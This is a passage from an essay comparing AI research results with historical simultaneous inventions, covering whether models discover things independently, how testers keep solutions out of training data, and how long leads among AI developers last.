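The agents could also have had help without any leak. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, and have not published their exact prompts. The agents and Mestre's group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

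Whichever account is right, a small group of people noticed the system more than a year before the agents did. The agents took 21 hours, which is good evidence that AI can search quickly. The system would probably have reached the public sooner if Mestre's group had published. Dario Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups were close.

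### Independence between models

As in the dispute over Bell's liquid transmitter, the important question for timing is whether the second inventor would have succeeded without the first.

By that test, it does not matter that a model learned from published papers. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same mathematicians, and that shared background helped make calculus possible. A model that picked up a result from somebody's unpublished draft would be more like Hancock, who had samples of Goodyear's rubber.

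Testers can keep such information out. Epoch AI reports that, as of 29 October, the training data of every model it had tested on the Erdős problems predated the first solution to any of them. The models also worked offline, with a library of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. They therefore could not have copied a finished solution, though they could still have picked up useful partial steps from more recent work.

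The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, is closer to an isolated group of inventors. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had already solved but whose proofs they had never published or posted online. In the second round the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees accepted at least one answer for seven of the problems. That makes seven likely rediscoveries out of a pool of known size, whereas historical lists of multiples don't come from a pool of known size. But the problems all had short proofs, and the contributors knew they could be solved.

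Models from different companies are less independent than the companies themselves, because their developers train them on much of the same text. The models may therefore overlook the same things, as the magnetron experts did. If two of them reach the same answer, that is weak evidence that a different kind of mind would have reached it too.

Tao also worries that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison 2026). Researchers therefore have reason to stop sharing promising ideas. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's claim to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem, when a leading mathematician said he had been working towards a solution with the company's AI. If such races become common, the time between rival discoveries will shrink because one effort provokes another, and historians will find it harder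 to tell which discoveries were independent.

### How long a lead lasts

Rival AI developers often reach similar results close together. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had both found the same flaw in EDK II, code that many servers use to start up. The flaw had existed for 18 years, far longer than the time between the two discoveries, and security researchers could have found it at any point if they had looked in the right place.

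The same happens with whole models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported advances in mathematics. thezvi's *AI #192* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index of model quality in late October. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, though thezvi, in *AI #197*, still preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

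The developers depend on much the same prerequisites. They buy chips from a few suppliers, read the same papers, train on similar text and hire from one another. Once one company has released a model that can do something, the others know it is possible, just as every government knew after 1952 that a hydrogen bomb was possible. They can also train their own models on that model's answers. A company therefore keeps its lead only until a rival makes use of what they both have.

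Anything a company can keep to itself may lengthen its lead, and computing power is the clearest example. In Tadepalli's formula, a rival with equally productive researchers but half the computing power for experiments would progress 27% more slowly, even if it knew all the leader's ideas.

Secrecy is another limit. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the acceleration would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR credited them with much of the recent speed-up. Comparisons of released models may therefore miss a lead that exists only inside a company.

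Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival when its private models double its pace, while the rival continues at the old speed. After a year, the rival would need sixteen months to reach the leader's position at that point. If the rival instead makes the same improvements four months after the leader, the lead stays at four months but represents twice as much progress. The history of near ties suggests the second outcome, but most of those inventors could not use their inventions to invent faster.

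A company can also choose to give up some of its lead. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety work. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, and Anthropic can't be sure how large its lead is, because its rivals have unreleased models too.
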